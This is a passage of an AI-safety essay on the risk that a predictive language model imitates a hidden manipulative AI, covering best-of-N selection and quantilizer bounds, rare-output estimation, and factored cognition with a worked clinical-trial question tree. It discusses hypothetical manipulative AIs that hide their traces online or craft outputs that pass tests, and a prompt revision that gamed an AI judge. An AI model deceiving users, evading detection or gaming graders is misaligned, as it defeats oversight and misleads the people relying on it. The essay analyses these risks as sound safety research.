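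Requesting the steps together is also slightly better than requesting them separately, but this result depends on the numbers chosen. With two steps, separate requests are better only if the two natural probabilities add up to less than 1 − (1 − n)/n, and here they add up to exactly 1. If both steps had a probability of 0.1 and n were 0.99, separate requests would succeed 82% of the time and the joint request only 50%.

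At n = 0.5, the user does best without the predictor. More generally, if a plan would succeed in reality with probability c, requesting it is better only when n is above 1/(2 − c). This threshold is never below 0.5, so a user should never request anything from a predictor that assigns a probability above 0.5 to a manipulative AI.

In these comparisons, an honest failure counts as exactly as bad as reading a manipulative AI's output. That may be fair if the aim is to solve alignment before a deadline and failure means catastrophe. It doesn't suit most other work, where a user whose step fails loses a week and can try again. Such a user should do the easy step themselves, and probably some of the harder ones too.

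### Many runs and correlated risks

If each run independently has a probability p of producing a manipulative output, a user can expect about one such output every 1/p runs. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one is about 1% after ten runs, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for requests with different risks, which is 1 minus the product of the chances that each run is fine.

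Rare outputs turn up with enough sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five assistants trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its single most likely response. When they took 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A few harmless samples are therefore weak evidence that a model won't produce a harmful output, though the study measured how often assistants comply with harmful requests, not how often a predictor imitates a hostile AI.

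However, the runs may not be independent. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that the predictor may have much more information than the user about whether a manipulative AI exists. A user might estimate a 1% risk for each run and plan a hundred runs.

- If the predictor itself gives the AI a 1% chance each time, the user will read at least one manipulative output with probability 63%.
- If the predictor is certain either way, and the 1% reflects only the user's ignorance of which, then either every run is fine or every run is bad. The total risk stays at 1%.
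- If the predictor's own figure is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the total risk is 43%.

A predictor that has more information than its user is therefore safer to question repeatedly. But if it assigns zero probability to a manipulative AI existing, even a very unlikely request won't make it predict one, so splitting the problem is no safer than asking for everything at once.

A manipulative AI could weaken this correlation by hiding its traces on the internet, which the predictor relies on to learn about the world. This would leave the predictor less certain. The authors argue that hiding need not change the average probability the predictor gives to the AI, but it makes the runs more independent, so doing many of them becomes more dangerous. They consider the amount of correlation an important open question. Comparing runs and taking a vote could reduce the damage from one bad output,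 provided that merely producing it does no harm.

### Picking the best sample is also a request

A user who tries to avoid ambitious prompts by describing an ordinary document, taking many samples and keeping only an excellent one is still making an ambitious request. The samples that pass a test have the same distribution as the samples a predictor would give if it were conditioned on the output passing.

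Suppose 1 sample in 1,000 is manipulative, manipulative samples always pass the user's test, and 1 natural sample in 1,000 passes. Out of a million samples, 1,000 manipulative ones and 999 natural ones pass, so about half of the accepted samples are manipulative. This is the earlier formula with n = 0.999 and x = 0.001. With an easier test that 1 natural sample in 10 passed, only about 1% of the accepted samples would be manipulative.

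The example assumes that manipulative samples pass the test more often than natural ones. If both passed at the same rate, selection would leave the manipulative share at 1 in 1,000. A weak predictor's imitation of a scheming AI might well fail a demanding technical test. But a user who tests how convincing a text is, or how highly readers rate it, is selecting for something a manipulative author would try to achieve.

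Taking the best of a fixed number of samples has a similar effect. *BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate this selection, derives the exact distribution of the selected sample. When samples are unlikely to repeat, choosing the best of N makes any particular output at most about N times as likely. If 1 in 1,000 samples is manipulative and manipulative samples always score highest, the best of 10 is manipulative about 1% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 63% of the time.

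Researchers often measure how far selection has moved a model from its original behaviour using KL divergence, which averages the change over all outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites log N − (N − 1)/N as an upper bound on this divergence for the best of N samples. The bound grows very slowly with N and is only 5.9 for 1,000 samples. But even when the average change is small, the probability of a rare exploit can rise a lot. Wahi notes that whether selection finds such an exploit depends on how common it was originally and how many samples the user draws.

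The same thing can happen when people select prompts. Wahi reports that one prompt revision in a production system raised the pass rate on an AI judge's test of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision used the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make the system identify defects more precisely. Someone looking for the capability elicitation frontier by trying many prompts should therefore count the search as part of the request, especially if a model does the grading.

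Training on rewards can also act as conditioning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that rewarding a model while penalising it for moving away from its original predictions amounts to updating those predictions on evidence supplied by the reward. So rewarding a predictor for brilliant work in effect conditions it on the work being brilliant, even if every prompt describes an ordinary author.

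### Quantilizers and their bound

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already studied how much harm selection can add. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people would probably do, ranks them by some measure of success, and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when choosing from the top 10%, and at most 100 times when choosing from the top 1%.

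The bound holds because choosing at random from the top 1% makes each action in that group 100 times as likely as before and every other action impossible. At worst, all the harmful actions are in the top group, and the expected harm rises a hundredfold. In the sampling example above, about 1 sample in 500 passed the test, so the limit is 500 times the original risk of 1 in 1,000, or one half. This matches the share of accepted samples that were manipulative. The example reaches the limit because it assumes that manipulative samples always pass.

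RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, observes that one can also model a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q is the likelihood that a human would have written the prompt. Since any particular prompt is very unlikely, the guarantee is very weak. This also shows why the effects of prompting and selection have to be combined. If a user's prompt describes a document with a natural probability of 0.1, and they keep 1 natural sample in 50, they should treat the natural probability as 0.002.

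Selecting among a predictor's outputs may therefore gain little. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers asking a predictor for a biologist's plan and taking the best of more and more samples. The best plan might come from the same biologist on their best day, from a better biologist who probably doesn't exist, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The post finds that quantilizing makes the results more dangerous to the extent that it makes them more powerful. It also requires many samples, since a thousand provide only ten doublings' worth of selection.

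A commenter on that post argues that this misses the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that simply maximise a score. The commenter expects the statistical downside of mild filtering to matter less than whether the base distribution was safe to start with. That seems right when the filter accepts one sample in five, but much less so when it accepts one in a thousand. The point about the base distribution is more serious. Cohen and colleagues raise a related concern about the penalty for straying from a predictor, which they distrust because the predictor only estimates what a trusted person would do. They would replace the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

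Another commenter noted that the guarantee needs a limit on hidden costs. *When to use quantilization* states this condition more precisely. The bound works when actions can turn out much worse than the score suggests, as long as the base distribution's expected loss is small. If hidden effects could be unlimited in both directions, any selection removes the guarantee. Only plain imitation would keep one, which for a predictor means taking a single sample and accepting whatever it contains.

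Repeated selection is more dangerous than the bound for one choice suggests. Suppose a user picks at random from the top eighth of samples at each of two steps. Each choice makes an answer at most 8 times as likely, but a particular pair of answers can become 64 times as likely. With ten steps and a choice from the top tenth each time, a particular combination can become ten billion times as likely. If harm comes from individual bad answers, the risks of the steps only add up. If harmless-looking answers can be dangerous in combination, the user has no useful guarantee, and choosing from a small top fraction at every step loses much of the benefit of splitting the problem.

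### The numbers nobody can measure yet

The formula needs n, and Lucassen and Hubinger only tell the user to estimate it "somehow". They leave open whether anyone can test it safely, since drawing samples until a manipulative one appears would cause the event the test is meant to prevent. Prompting the predictor with a question about hidden AIs and recording how often it continues with "yes" wouldn't help much either, because that would mostly measure what people write on the subject.

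Even with safe samples, n could be too small to estimate by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when an event's probability is far below one over the number of samples, the event almost never appears, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. That difference could decide whether a request is safe. The ten-step solution with x at 0.1 per step has a natural probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The output is manipulative about half the time if the predictor gives manipulative AIs a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, but almost certainly natural if it gives them 10⁻²⁰.

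Better methods exist for rare outputs that people can recognise. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. This lets them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead estimates how much of a model's internal activity leads to the rare event. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small tests to large numbers of queries. When they used 900 samples to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

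All of these methods need a way to tell whether the event has happened. That is easy for instructions on making chlorine gas, one of the cases Jones and colleagues used. It is much harder for a research paper whose author is trying to make it look honest, and nobody has a collection of real examples of such papers from which to build the altered model. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for another.

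The natural probability x is easier to estimate, at least for ordinary documents. Conferences accept thousands of papers a year, so a user can be nearly certain that some paper of a common type would exist without a manipulative AI. A five-year project by the world's best researchers has no such record, and two reasonable people's estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. The predictor's own estimate, which determines the output, might differ from both. Modest requests are therefore less risky, and their risk is easier to estimate.

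## Splitting a problem into steps a person could do

Research on factored cognition offers practical ways to divide a problem into what Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (*Factored Cognition Primer*, 2022) call "many small and mostly independent tasks". They worked at Ought, a non-profit that tried the idea first with people and then with language models.

### Question trees and HCH

Paul Christiano described the idealised version, HCH, in 2016. A person called Hugh receives a question and has a machine that answers any other question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to define precisely what a person's judgment would be after ideal reflection, though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

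Nobody can build an endless tree, but a predictor can take the place of the machine. In Christiano's practical version, the predictor predicts what a person would write after consulting other predictions of the same kind. He pointed out that this is very different from asking the predictor what HCH as a whole would answer. No person could write the final answer of an endless tree of researchers, so asking for it goes far above the human ceiling, while asking for what one person would write with a few earlier answers at hand can stay below it. However, Christiano expected the step-by-step version to make worse predictions.

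Ought (2018) turned the idea into a procedure that people could follow. Each person gets one question in a workspace, where they can answer it, make notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person, who has the same options and sends an answer back to the person who asked. Each workspace has a budget that the person divides among the subquestions, which limits how large the tree of questions can grow. Each person works only for a short time, such as 15 minutes, and sees only their own question and the answers to their subquestions. Any reasoning that takes longer than the time limit therefore has to be written down, where someone can inspect it.

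Some questions are about material too long to copy into a message. For example, a question about why a character in a novel crashed the car can't include the whole novel. Ought therefore let messages contain pointers, which work like links. A person can open the book at the relevant place, or pass the pointer on without reading anything.

People following these rules could in principle carry out any computer program. Ought therefore reasoned that if the method fails on a problem, it is because nobody could work out the right program through short tasks. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is a hard case. A student who gets that far has built up intuitions by solving dozens of easier problems. Someone with 15 minutes lacks those intuitions, and Ought was unsure how to replace this kind of learning. A predictor may have less trouble, because its training data already includes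 many textbooks and a prompt can describe an author who knows the subject well.

Other tasks divide easily. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of summarising a book. A model summarises each page, then summarises groups of summaries, until one summary covers the whole book. The result may still miss the overall plot, which no single page contains. *AGISF Week 4* also points out that some work has to happen in sequence however many people help, and expresses doubt that short, context-free tasks can add up to everything.

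### A research paper, divided into questions

Suppose a user wants to know whether the main claim of a long research paper holds. The paper reports a trial in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania, where researchers gave young children in some communities the antibiotic azithromycin and children in others a placebo, to test whether the drug reduces deaths. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) includes a question tree for one part of this job, deciding whether the trial used a placebo. The larger tree below is invented, except for the part under 2b, which is a shortened version of the published tree.

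**Does the trial give good reason to believe that azithromycin reduced child deaths?**

1. What exactly does the paper claim?
   - Which sentence of the abstract gives the main result?
   - How large an effect does it report?
2. Was the comparison fair?
   - a. Did the researchers choose at random which communities got the drug?
   - b. Did the other communities get a convincing placebo?
     - For each paragraph of the paper: does it show that the trial used a placebo?
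     - Could families tell which treatment their children had received?
   - c. Did a similar share of each group stay in the trial to the end?
3. Do the numbers support the claim?
   - How many children took part in each group, for how long, and how many died?
   - What death rates do those numbers give? (A calculator answers this one.)
   - Does the margin of error rule out no effect at all?
4. Does the claim stay within the evidence, or does it cover ages and places that the trial did not?

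A competent reader could answer any of the lowest questions in a few minutes, and the question about a single paragraph in seconds. If the paper has 60 paragraphs, that question becomes 60 calls to the predictor, which can all run at once. Stuhlmüller and colleagues wrote a program that does this with the same paper. For each paragraph, it prompts the model to judge whether the paragraph answers a given question, and records the probability the model assigns to "yes". For the question "What was the study population?", the first paragraph scored 0.02 and a later one 0.47. The program then passes the few highest-scoring paragraphs to another call, which writes the answer.

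The prompt for each step should be the start of a document in which the answer comes next. The following invented one would do for the paragraph question:

> *Reading Clinical Trials: Exercises for Medical Students* (2019)
>
> **Exercise 12.** A placebo is a dummy treatment that looks like the real one. Decide whether each paragraph below shows that the trial used a placebo. Answer yes, no or unclear, and give your reason in one sentence.
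>
> *Paragraph A.* "Families in the comparison group joined a waiting list and received the vitamin syrup a year later."
>
> *Solution:* No. These families received nothing during the trial, so they knew which group they were in.
>
> *Paragraph B.* "Recruitment took place in 40 villages between March and June."
>
> *Solution:* Unclear. The paragraph does not mention what the comparison group received.
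>
> *Paragraph C.* [The user inserts a paragraph from the paper here.]
>
> *Solution:*

Reppert and colleagues used a similar imaginary textbook for the related question of how many participants had followed the rules of a trial. They found that it made the model less likely to make things up, because the solution to an exercise rarely goes beyond the text of the exercise. More generally, prompts that imitated a suitable kind of document worked better than plain instructions, though they did not test this systematically. The format also suits the limit to work a human could produce, because exercises with solutions are very common and people wrote nearly all the textbooks of 2019. A textbook from that year could also discuss this trial, which appeared in 2018.

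The user also needs a rule for combining the answers. For the placebo question, Reppert and colleagues used a simple one:

- If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the answer is no.
- Otherwise, if any paragraph indicates a placebo, the answer is yes.
- If no paragraph indicates either, the answer is no.

A few lines of ordinary code can apply this without another call to the predictor. For the whole tree, the user could accept the claim if the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all favorable, reject it if any is clearly unfavorable, and read the relevant passages themselves if anything remains unclear.

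A fixed rule for combining the answers can give the wrong verdict even when every answer is right. A placebo matters more when patients report their own pain than when researchers count deaths, so a trial that counts deaths could be convincing without one. The predictor can combine the answers instead. The prompt in Ought's *Recursive amplification* lists the subquestions and their answers as background information, then repeats the main question. This leaves room for judgment, but it is harder to check than a rule, and the last call depends on the text of earlier ones.

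### How small to make the steps

Reppert and colleagues started with large steps and split only those that failed. They ran a crude version on papers whose right answers they already had, read the record of every call to find where each mistake began, and then improved that step or divided it further.

Their first version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and answered from it. It got the placebo question wrong for 14 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the program had failed to select the paragraph that made this clearest. They then posed the question about every paragraph instead of searching for the best one, and accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

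They could also see from the record that one of their splits was useless. A separate branch of the tree involved listing the groups in the trial, checking whether any looked like a placebo group, and checking whether participants could tell which group they were in. Whenever the second step turned up a likely placebo group, the answer at the third was that participants might be able to tell, and the branch ended with "unclear". Almost all the improvement came from the paragraph question, so a user with the same results could drop the other branch.

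Very small steps also have drawbacks. Ought considered how people might judge whether two sentences contradict each other without relying on their own grasp of the language, by building up each sentence's meaning from every possible pair of phrases. This would take far too many steps to carry out, and designing them would be much harder than answering the original question. Ought accepted such large trees of steps in theory because it hoped to train a model to imitate their results. Each extra call also adds a little simulation risk, so there is no reason to divide a question that a person could answer in a few minutes.

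The most direct way to check that a person could do a step is to have someone try it, with the same prompt the model would get and a time limit. The software Stuhlmüller and colleagues describe has a mode for this, in which the user types every answer in place of the model. If the user gets stuck on a step, that step needs to be split or given more information.

Agreement between people is another useful check. For their reference answers, Reppert and colleagues had two paid workers answer each question separately, and then a trusted member of staff reviewed both answers. People agreed strongly about the placebo question, but overall the reviewers had to make substantial changes more often than not. So a step that looks like a few minutes of easy reading can still be too hard for a typical person in a hurry. In that case, the prompt should describe an expert or the step should be smaller.

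A person must be able to do each step, and the predictor must also assign a high probability to a person having written the text. Ranking the paragraphs of a 60-paragraph paper by comparing every pair would take 1,770 comparisons. Each comparison is easy and would look normal in a book of exercises. But no one publishes a list of 1,770 of them, so a prompt that included all the comparisons so far would look like the output of a program.

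### How much each step sees

In Ought's scheme, a person sees almost nothing of the larger problem. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025) did much the same with a language model in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. Their program leaves the questions higher up the tree out of each prompt, which keeps prompts short however deep the tree gets. Every subquestion therefore has to include all the data and instructions needed to answer it.

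Subquestions often lack the context needed to answer them. In the example tree, nobody can work out whether families could tell the treatments apart without knowing what the treatments were. Reppert and colleagues found the same problem with paragraphs that described a group of patients but didn't identify their experiment. They had a model add the missing context to each paragraph in square brackets. Adding this step to the program raised its accuracy at listing a paper's experiments from 55% to 65%. But its accuracy at describing how well patients had kept to the treatment fell from 61% to 54%, perhaps because those passages were already clear and the additions distracted the model. The test was small, but it suggests adding context only to steps that fail without it.

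Leaving context out can also protect a step from bias. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes a test in which the prompt contained something misleading, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11 points when the model reasoned in a single response, but by only 4 when it answered subquestions in separate calls. Most subquestions left out the misleading part, so it influenced their answers less.

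With a base model, context is also evidence about who wrote the text. A question about placebos looks like a medical exercise. If the prompt adds that this is step 212 of an automated project to solve AI alignment, the same question looks like part of an AI system's working notes. So each step should include the facts it needs, such as the names of the two treatments, but not the purpose of the project. Ought also thought that keeping messages to a sentence or two would leave less room for some kinds of security problem.

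### Who chooses the split

Dividing a problem by hand gives the most control but takes the most time. If the same type of question comes up repeatedly, it is worth writing a program that always splits it the same way. Such programs can transfer to other subjects. Reppert and colleagues developed one on medical trials, then applied it to questions about language technology research, where accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. They changed only the worked examples in the prompt, replacing them with examples from the new subject.

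The predictor can also do the splitting. Ought's *Asking subquestions* prompts the model for two to five subquestions that make sense on their own. When the main question was how the supplement creatine affects cognition, the model returned five. Two only ask for definitions of creatine and cognition, which are easy to give, two ask about benefits and side effects, and one repeats the original question. A better split might have asked which trials exist, how large they were and whether they agree. Users should check that every subquestion is easier than the question it came from, since otherwise splitting adds questions without bringing an answer any closer.

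Splitting a problem also requires deciding when to stop. The program in *Recursive amplification* stops after a fixed number of levels. Splitting each question into five produces 30 subquestions after two levels. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues instead let the model end the splitting by replying that a problem is small enough to solve directly.

Ought also hoped to use the tree to choose the method. The first subquestion would be what approach to take, and the second would be what result that approach gives. If people spend more of the budget on the first subquestion, they may find a completely different and better approach. Choosing the method this way is probably necessary for problems that nobody yet knows how to divide. But it makes the first answer far more important than the rest, because a manipulative plan could influence every step below it. A plan is usually short, so a user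 who lets the predictor write one should read it carefully before running any steps.

### Steps that suit people and steps that suit the model

Even an honest plan may suit the model poorly. Hubinger and colleagues expect that users will need step-by-step reasoning to get competitive work out of any predictor, partly because it divides one difficult prediction into several easier ones. But if the model imitates a person planning the work, it will tend to choose steps that suit a person. People and models are good at different things, so the model may choose subtasks it does badly and miss ones it would do well.

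A human reviewer might read a long paper over several sessions and check the percentages mentally along the way. A current model can take in the whole paper at once, but a base model may get the percentages wrong. Splitting up the reading would then waste effort, while the percentage calculations would need to be separate steps or go to a calculator.

Splitting a task for a model can also involve details that someone planning it for a person would have no reason to consider. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues had a model join one letter from each word in a list. They asked for a space between the letters because models process text in chunks called tokens, and letters written without spaces can merge into different tokens, which might confuse later steps.

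Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem and suggest two partial remedies. One is to predict a person, or a group of people, with strengths and weaknesses like the model's. People vary enough that such a person might exist. But the better the description fits the model, the higher the probability the predictor is likely to assign to this "person" being an AI. Someone who takes in 60 pages instantly, knows something about every field and can't add reliably sounds very much like a language model. A milder description, such as a widely read reviewer who does every sum on a calculator, is much safer but fits the model less well.

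The other remedy is to predict an ordinary person whose job is to divide the problem into steps that suit an AI. The author is still human, so nothing in the prompt directly suggests an AI author. But the prompt shows that AI systems exist in the author's world, and one of them might have written or influenced the text. Hubinger and colleagues think this may be less bad than the first drawback.

By late 2026 it also seems less important than it did in 2023, at least for prompts set in the present. People now write instructions for AI systems every day, and a recent document implies a world with AI in it. But the remedy doesn't work with an early date. A plan dated 2014 that divides a task to suit a language model would look very strange, and the user would lose the protection the date was supposed to give.

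A user can also keep this tailoring out of the prompts. Reppert and colleagues found the model's weak points by testing, and changed their program to avoid them. The placebo prompt doesn't need to explain why the user is asking about one paragraph at a time. A user can also send the sums to a calculator without mentioning it in the prompt.

This works only when someone understands the problem well enough to divide it without the predictor's help. People have judged medical trials for decades, so a good list of questions already exists. In alignment research, finding the right questions may be most of the work. If so, the predictor would have to write the plan, and the user would have to choose between a plan that a person could have written and one that suggests an AI wrote it.

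### Whether splitting gives better answers

EleutherAI, an open research group, provided early evidence by testing OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on arithmetic. In one test, the model evaluated nested expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), either directly or by writing out each step in a single response. In another, it evaluated functions that depended on several other functions, using separate calls to list the values it needed and to combine them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

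| Levels of nesting | Expressions, answered directly | Expressions, steps written out | Functions, answered directly | Functions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Splitting helped at every level, though accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew, since one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. EleutherAI also tested whether extra computation alone explained the gain on nested expressions, by padding the direct prompts with spaces until they were as long as the worked solutions. The padding lowered accuracy slightly, from 15.4% to 13.9% at the first level, so the gain came from the steps.

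Writing out steps did not help with harder word problems. With or without worked solutions in the prompt, GPT-3 scored about 22% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the difficult part was working out which calculation to do, which the example solutions often skipped.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a stronger model, an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions required several facts. For example, the question of whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch was split into three subquestions: what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big Great Danes are, and how big the pouch is.

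| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, after seeing examples | 79.7% |
| Reason step by step in one response (chain of thought) | 86.0% |
| Ask and answer subquestions in one response | 85.6% |
| Answer each subquestion in a separate call | 81.8% |

Separate calls scored two points higher than direct answers but four points lower than chain of thought. However, when the researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, the final answer changed about a third of the time with separate calls, compared with a tenth of the time with chain of thought. A user who reads the steps of a split answer therefore learns more about where the answer came from.

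Reppert and colleagues got a much larger gain on a realistic task. Their question tree was right about the placebo in 98% of trials, compared with 69% when the paper was put into a single prompt. When the model also had to describe the placebo, the tree scored 65% and the single prompt 30%. But the tree had an advantage in this comparison. The model could handle only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, at a time, so a single prompt often left out much of the paper, while the tree covered all of it. The tree also used far more computation.

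Current models can read a whole paper in one prompt, so much of this advantage may be gone. A simple keyword search also answered the yes-or-no question correctly 94% of the time, but it scored only 10% on the descriptions. The descriptions are therefore better evidence that the tree helped, though they covered only 20 trials.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both approaches about the same amount of computation. Their program used Meta's assistant Llama 3 70B to split a problem, solve the pieces and merge the results. The competing methods had the model solve the whole problem step by step several times and then pick the most consistent answer. Splitting the letter-joining task did not help on short lists. It began to do better somewhere between 20 and 50 words when the prompts included examples of the task, and between 10 and 20 words when they included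 only examples of other tasks. On a second task, which was to replace each word with its length and reverse the list, splitting did better from about seven words.

The researchers had expected a crossover like this. If a model almost always solves a problem in one attempt, splitting can't help much, and dividing the problem and merging the results create new chances for mistakes. As problems grow, the single attempt gets worse, until splitting gives better results despite those extra mistakes. Other kinds of work probably have a crossover too, but it will come at a different problem size for each task and model, and it should move towards larger problems as models improve.

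Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had raised a more basic doubt in a 2023 discussion with Christiano. He knew of no "not-extremely-gerry-mandered task" where splitting beat good prompting. By splitting, he meant systems that start a separate process for a subproblem and pass its result back up, not prompts that merely get a model to reason more carefully. Christiano gave a 50% chance that splitting with hidden context would eventually improve performance about as much as chain of thought.

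Another commenter gave Voyager as an example. It is a program that plays Minecraft by combining several calls to a language model, and it performs worse without some of its parts. Habryka agreed that this was a good example, but suspected that a company wanting the same result would mostly train the model directly on the task, and that the surrounding program would then matter much less.

Later results address only part of Habryka's objection. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues show that splitting can do better at equal computation, but they tested it on list puzzles that a short computer program would solve perfectly, which are close to the contrived tasks Habryka had in mind. Reppert and colleagues had already used a natural task, but they did not equalize computation, and no single prompt in their comparison could hold the whole paper. The results of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, on ordinary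 questions, support Habryka's view. None of these studies shows splitting beating a well-written single prompt on a natural task at equal computation.

Splitting is meant to keep each request below the human ceiling, so the safeguard doesn't require it to be more accurate than chain of thought. If a single call would also stay below the ceiling, the user should choose whichever method gives better answers, which for a question about Scooby-Doo is chain of thought. If the single call would have to describe a document that hardly anyone could have written, splitting may be worth the loss of four points of accuracy.

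## Passing results from one step to the next

A user who splits a problem must then combine the answers. In a parallel split, no step uses another step's output. For example, the user can ask in separate prompts whether each of a paper's 60 paragraphs mentions a placebo, then combine the answers with a few lines of code. In a serial split, later prompts include earlier results, as when the predictor is given all 60 answers and asked for a verdict on the trial.

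A lot of research has to be done in sequence, because nobody can design the second experiment before seeing the results of the first. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that a user can't safely give a predictor its own earlier output as a premise. If so, users can only split a problem into parts that can be solved in parallel, which rules out most of factored cognition, including HCH.

### How a serial chain becomes less believable

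Longer predicted periods are riskier, so a user who wants three years of research might ask for one year at a time. The user first requests a report dated a year from now. In a second prompt, the user presents that report as already existing today and requests the next year's report, so each prediction covers only one year.

But the second prompt then contains a year of research that appeared overnight, and the third contains two years' worth. Each step makes the natural explanations less likely, but doesn't make it less likely that a hidden AI staged everything.

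Suppose people have an even chance of making the required progress in any given year. Suppose also a 1 in 100 chance that a year's unseen progress appears overnight, perhaps because a team worked in secret. The second prompt then has a natural probability of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, and the third has 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.00005. The table applies the risk formula with a 0.99 probability that no manipulative AI is at work. For comparison, the last two columns show a chain in which each report keeps its own date, so the third prompt covers three years.

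| Step | Earlier reports dated today: natural probability | Chance the new output is natural | Earlier reports keep their dates: natural probability | Chance the new output is natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 98% | 0.5 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 33% | 0.25 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.00005 | 0.5% | 0.125 | 93% |

Moving the reports to today's date is far worse than asking for three years of research in one document, which would also have a natural probability of 0.125. If the problem had split into three independent questions, each with a natural probability of 0.5, all three answers would be natural 94% of the time.

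The probability falls less steeply if one explanation covers all the early results. For example, a secret team that was a year ahead of everyone else might well have been two years ahead. If the second report has an even chance of existing given the first, the third output is natural 20% of the time instead of 0.5%, which is still a bad risk.

Hubinger and colleagues also note that the improbability can't compound forever, because the predictor will eventually reach the correct explanation, that a predictor like itself wrote the reports. They still consider this dangerous, since the predictor may not predict that such a system would be aligned. Text from 2026 contains a great deal about such systems, so a predictor trained on it may reach the correct explanation after fewer steps than a model from 2023 would.

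### Why continuing a document is different

The objection seems at first to rule out any long answer, because a predictor writes one word at a time and uses the words it has already written as premises for the next.

But sampling doesn't raise the risk on average. Suppose that before it starts writing, the predictor assigns a 2% chance that the author is an AI. It will then write what an AI would write about 2% of the time. Some samples will look more machine-like and raise the chance to perhaps 10%, others will lower it, and the average over all samples will stay at 2%. The average may change if the user keeps only the best samples or always takes the most likely next word, because both add a demand on the output.

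So the predictor's own words don't lower the natural probability as long as they stay in the same document, under the date it wrote them for. The probability falls when the user adds something the predictor did not expect, such as a new date or a demand for another year of progress. In the chain with the original dates, the demands alone lower it from 0.5 to 0.125.

The research was divided into years to keep each period short, and keeping the dates in order loses that benefit. If three years gave a hostile AI enough extra time to lower the 0.99 to 0.97, the third output would be natural about 80% of the time instead of 93%. The user can still read each report before asking for the next, and stop if one looks wrong.

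### Using an answer to write the next question

In 2022, Adam Jermyn argued that a user can safely ask a question, read the answer and use it to write new questions. Jermyn saw the danger in recursion, where the predicted people consult the same predictor and it has to predict itself. One suggested use was to ask for several forecasts of the next five years of research, then ask what the researchers wish they had done instead, and use the replies to decide what to ask next.

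Jermyn's claim and the 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues are about different things, though they seem to contradict each other directly. Jermyn allowed the user to learn from an answer, while the paper rules out putting the answer into the next prompt as an established fact. Jermyn also co-wrote the paper, and had already rejected importing future research into the present for the reason it gives.

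Having a person read one answer and write the next question doesn't automatically remove the problem, because the predictor receives only the text of the prompt, with no record of how the user came to write it. If someone could easily have written the question without the earlier answer, using the answer to write it doesn't make the question any more unusual. But a question that only someone with the answer could have written gives the predictor much the same evidence as the answer would.

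Suppose the first step produced the idea that a model writes longer reasoning when it is hiding an ability. The user now wants a safety test based on this. Here are three invented ways to begin the next prompt:

- **As news.** "Since last night's discovery that hidden abilities lengthen a model's reasoning, laboratories have been redesigning their tests."
- **As a supposition.** "Exercise 4. Suppose that a model writes longer reasoning when it hides an ability. Design an experiment that could detect this."
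- **As a question.** "What can the length of a model's reasoning tell us during a safety test?"

The first is plausible only if the discovery has happened. The second requires only an author who thought the idea worth an exercise, and textbooks contain many suppositions, including false ones. Anyone interested in safety tests might ask the third, but it doesn't state the direction of the effect, so the predictor may not continue it as intended.

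Presenting a result as a supposition stops working once the result is too detailed. An exercise that begins "Suppose that the following 40-page theory is correct" is strange, and if the theory is excellent, the predictor still has to account for who wrote it. Changing "we found" to "suppose" removes the claim that a discovery happened, but the content is still evidence that it did.

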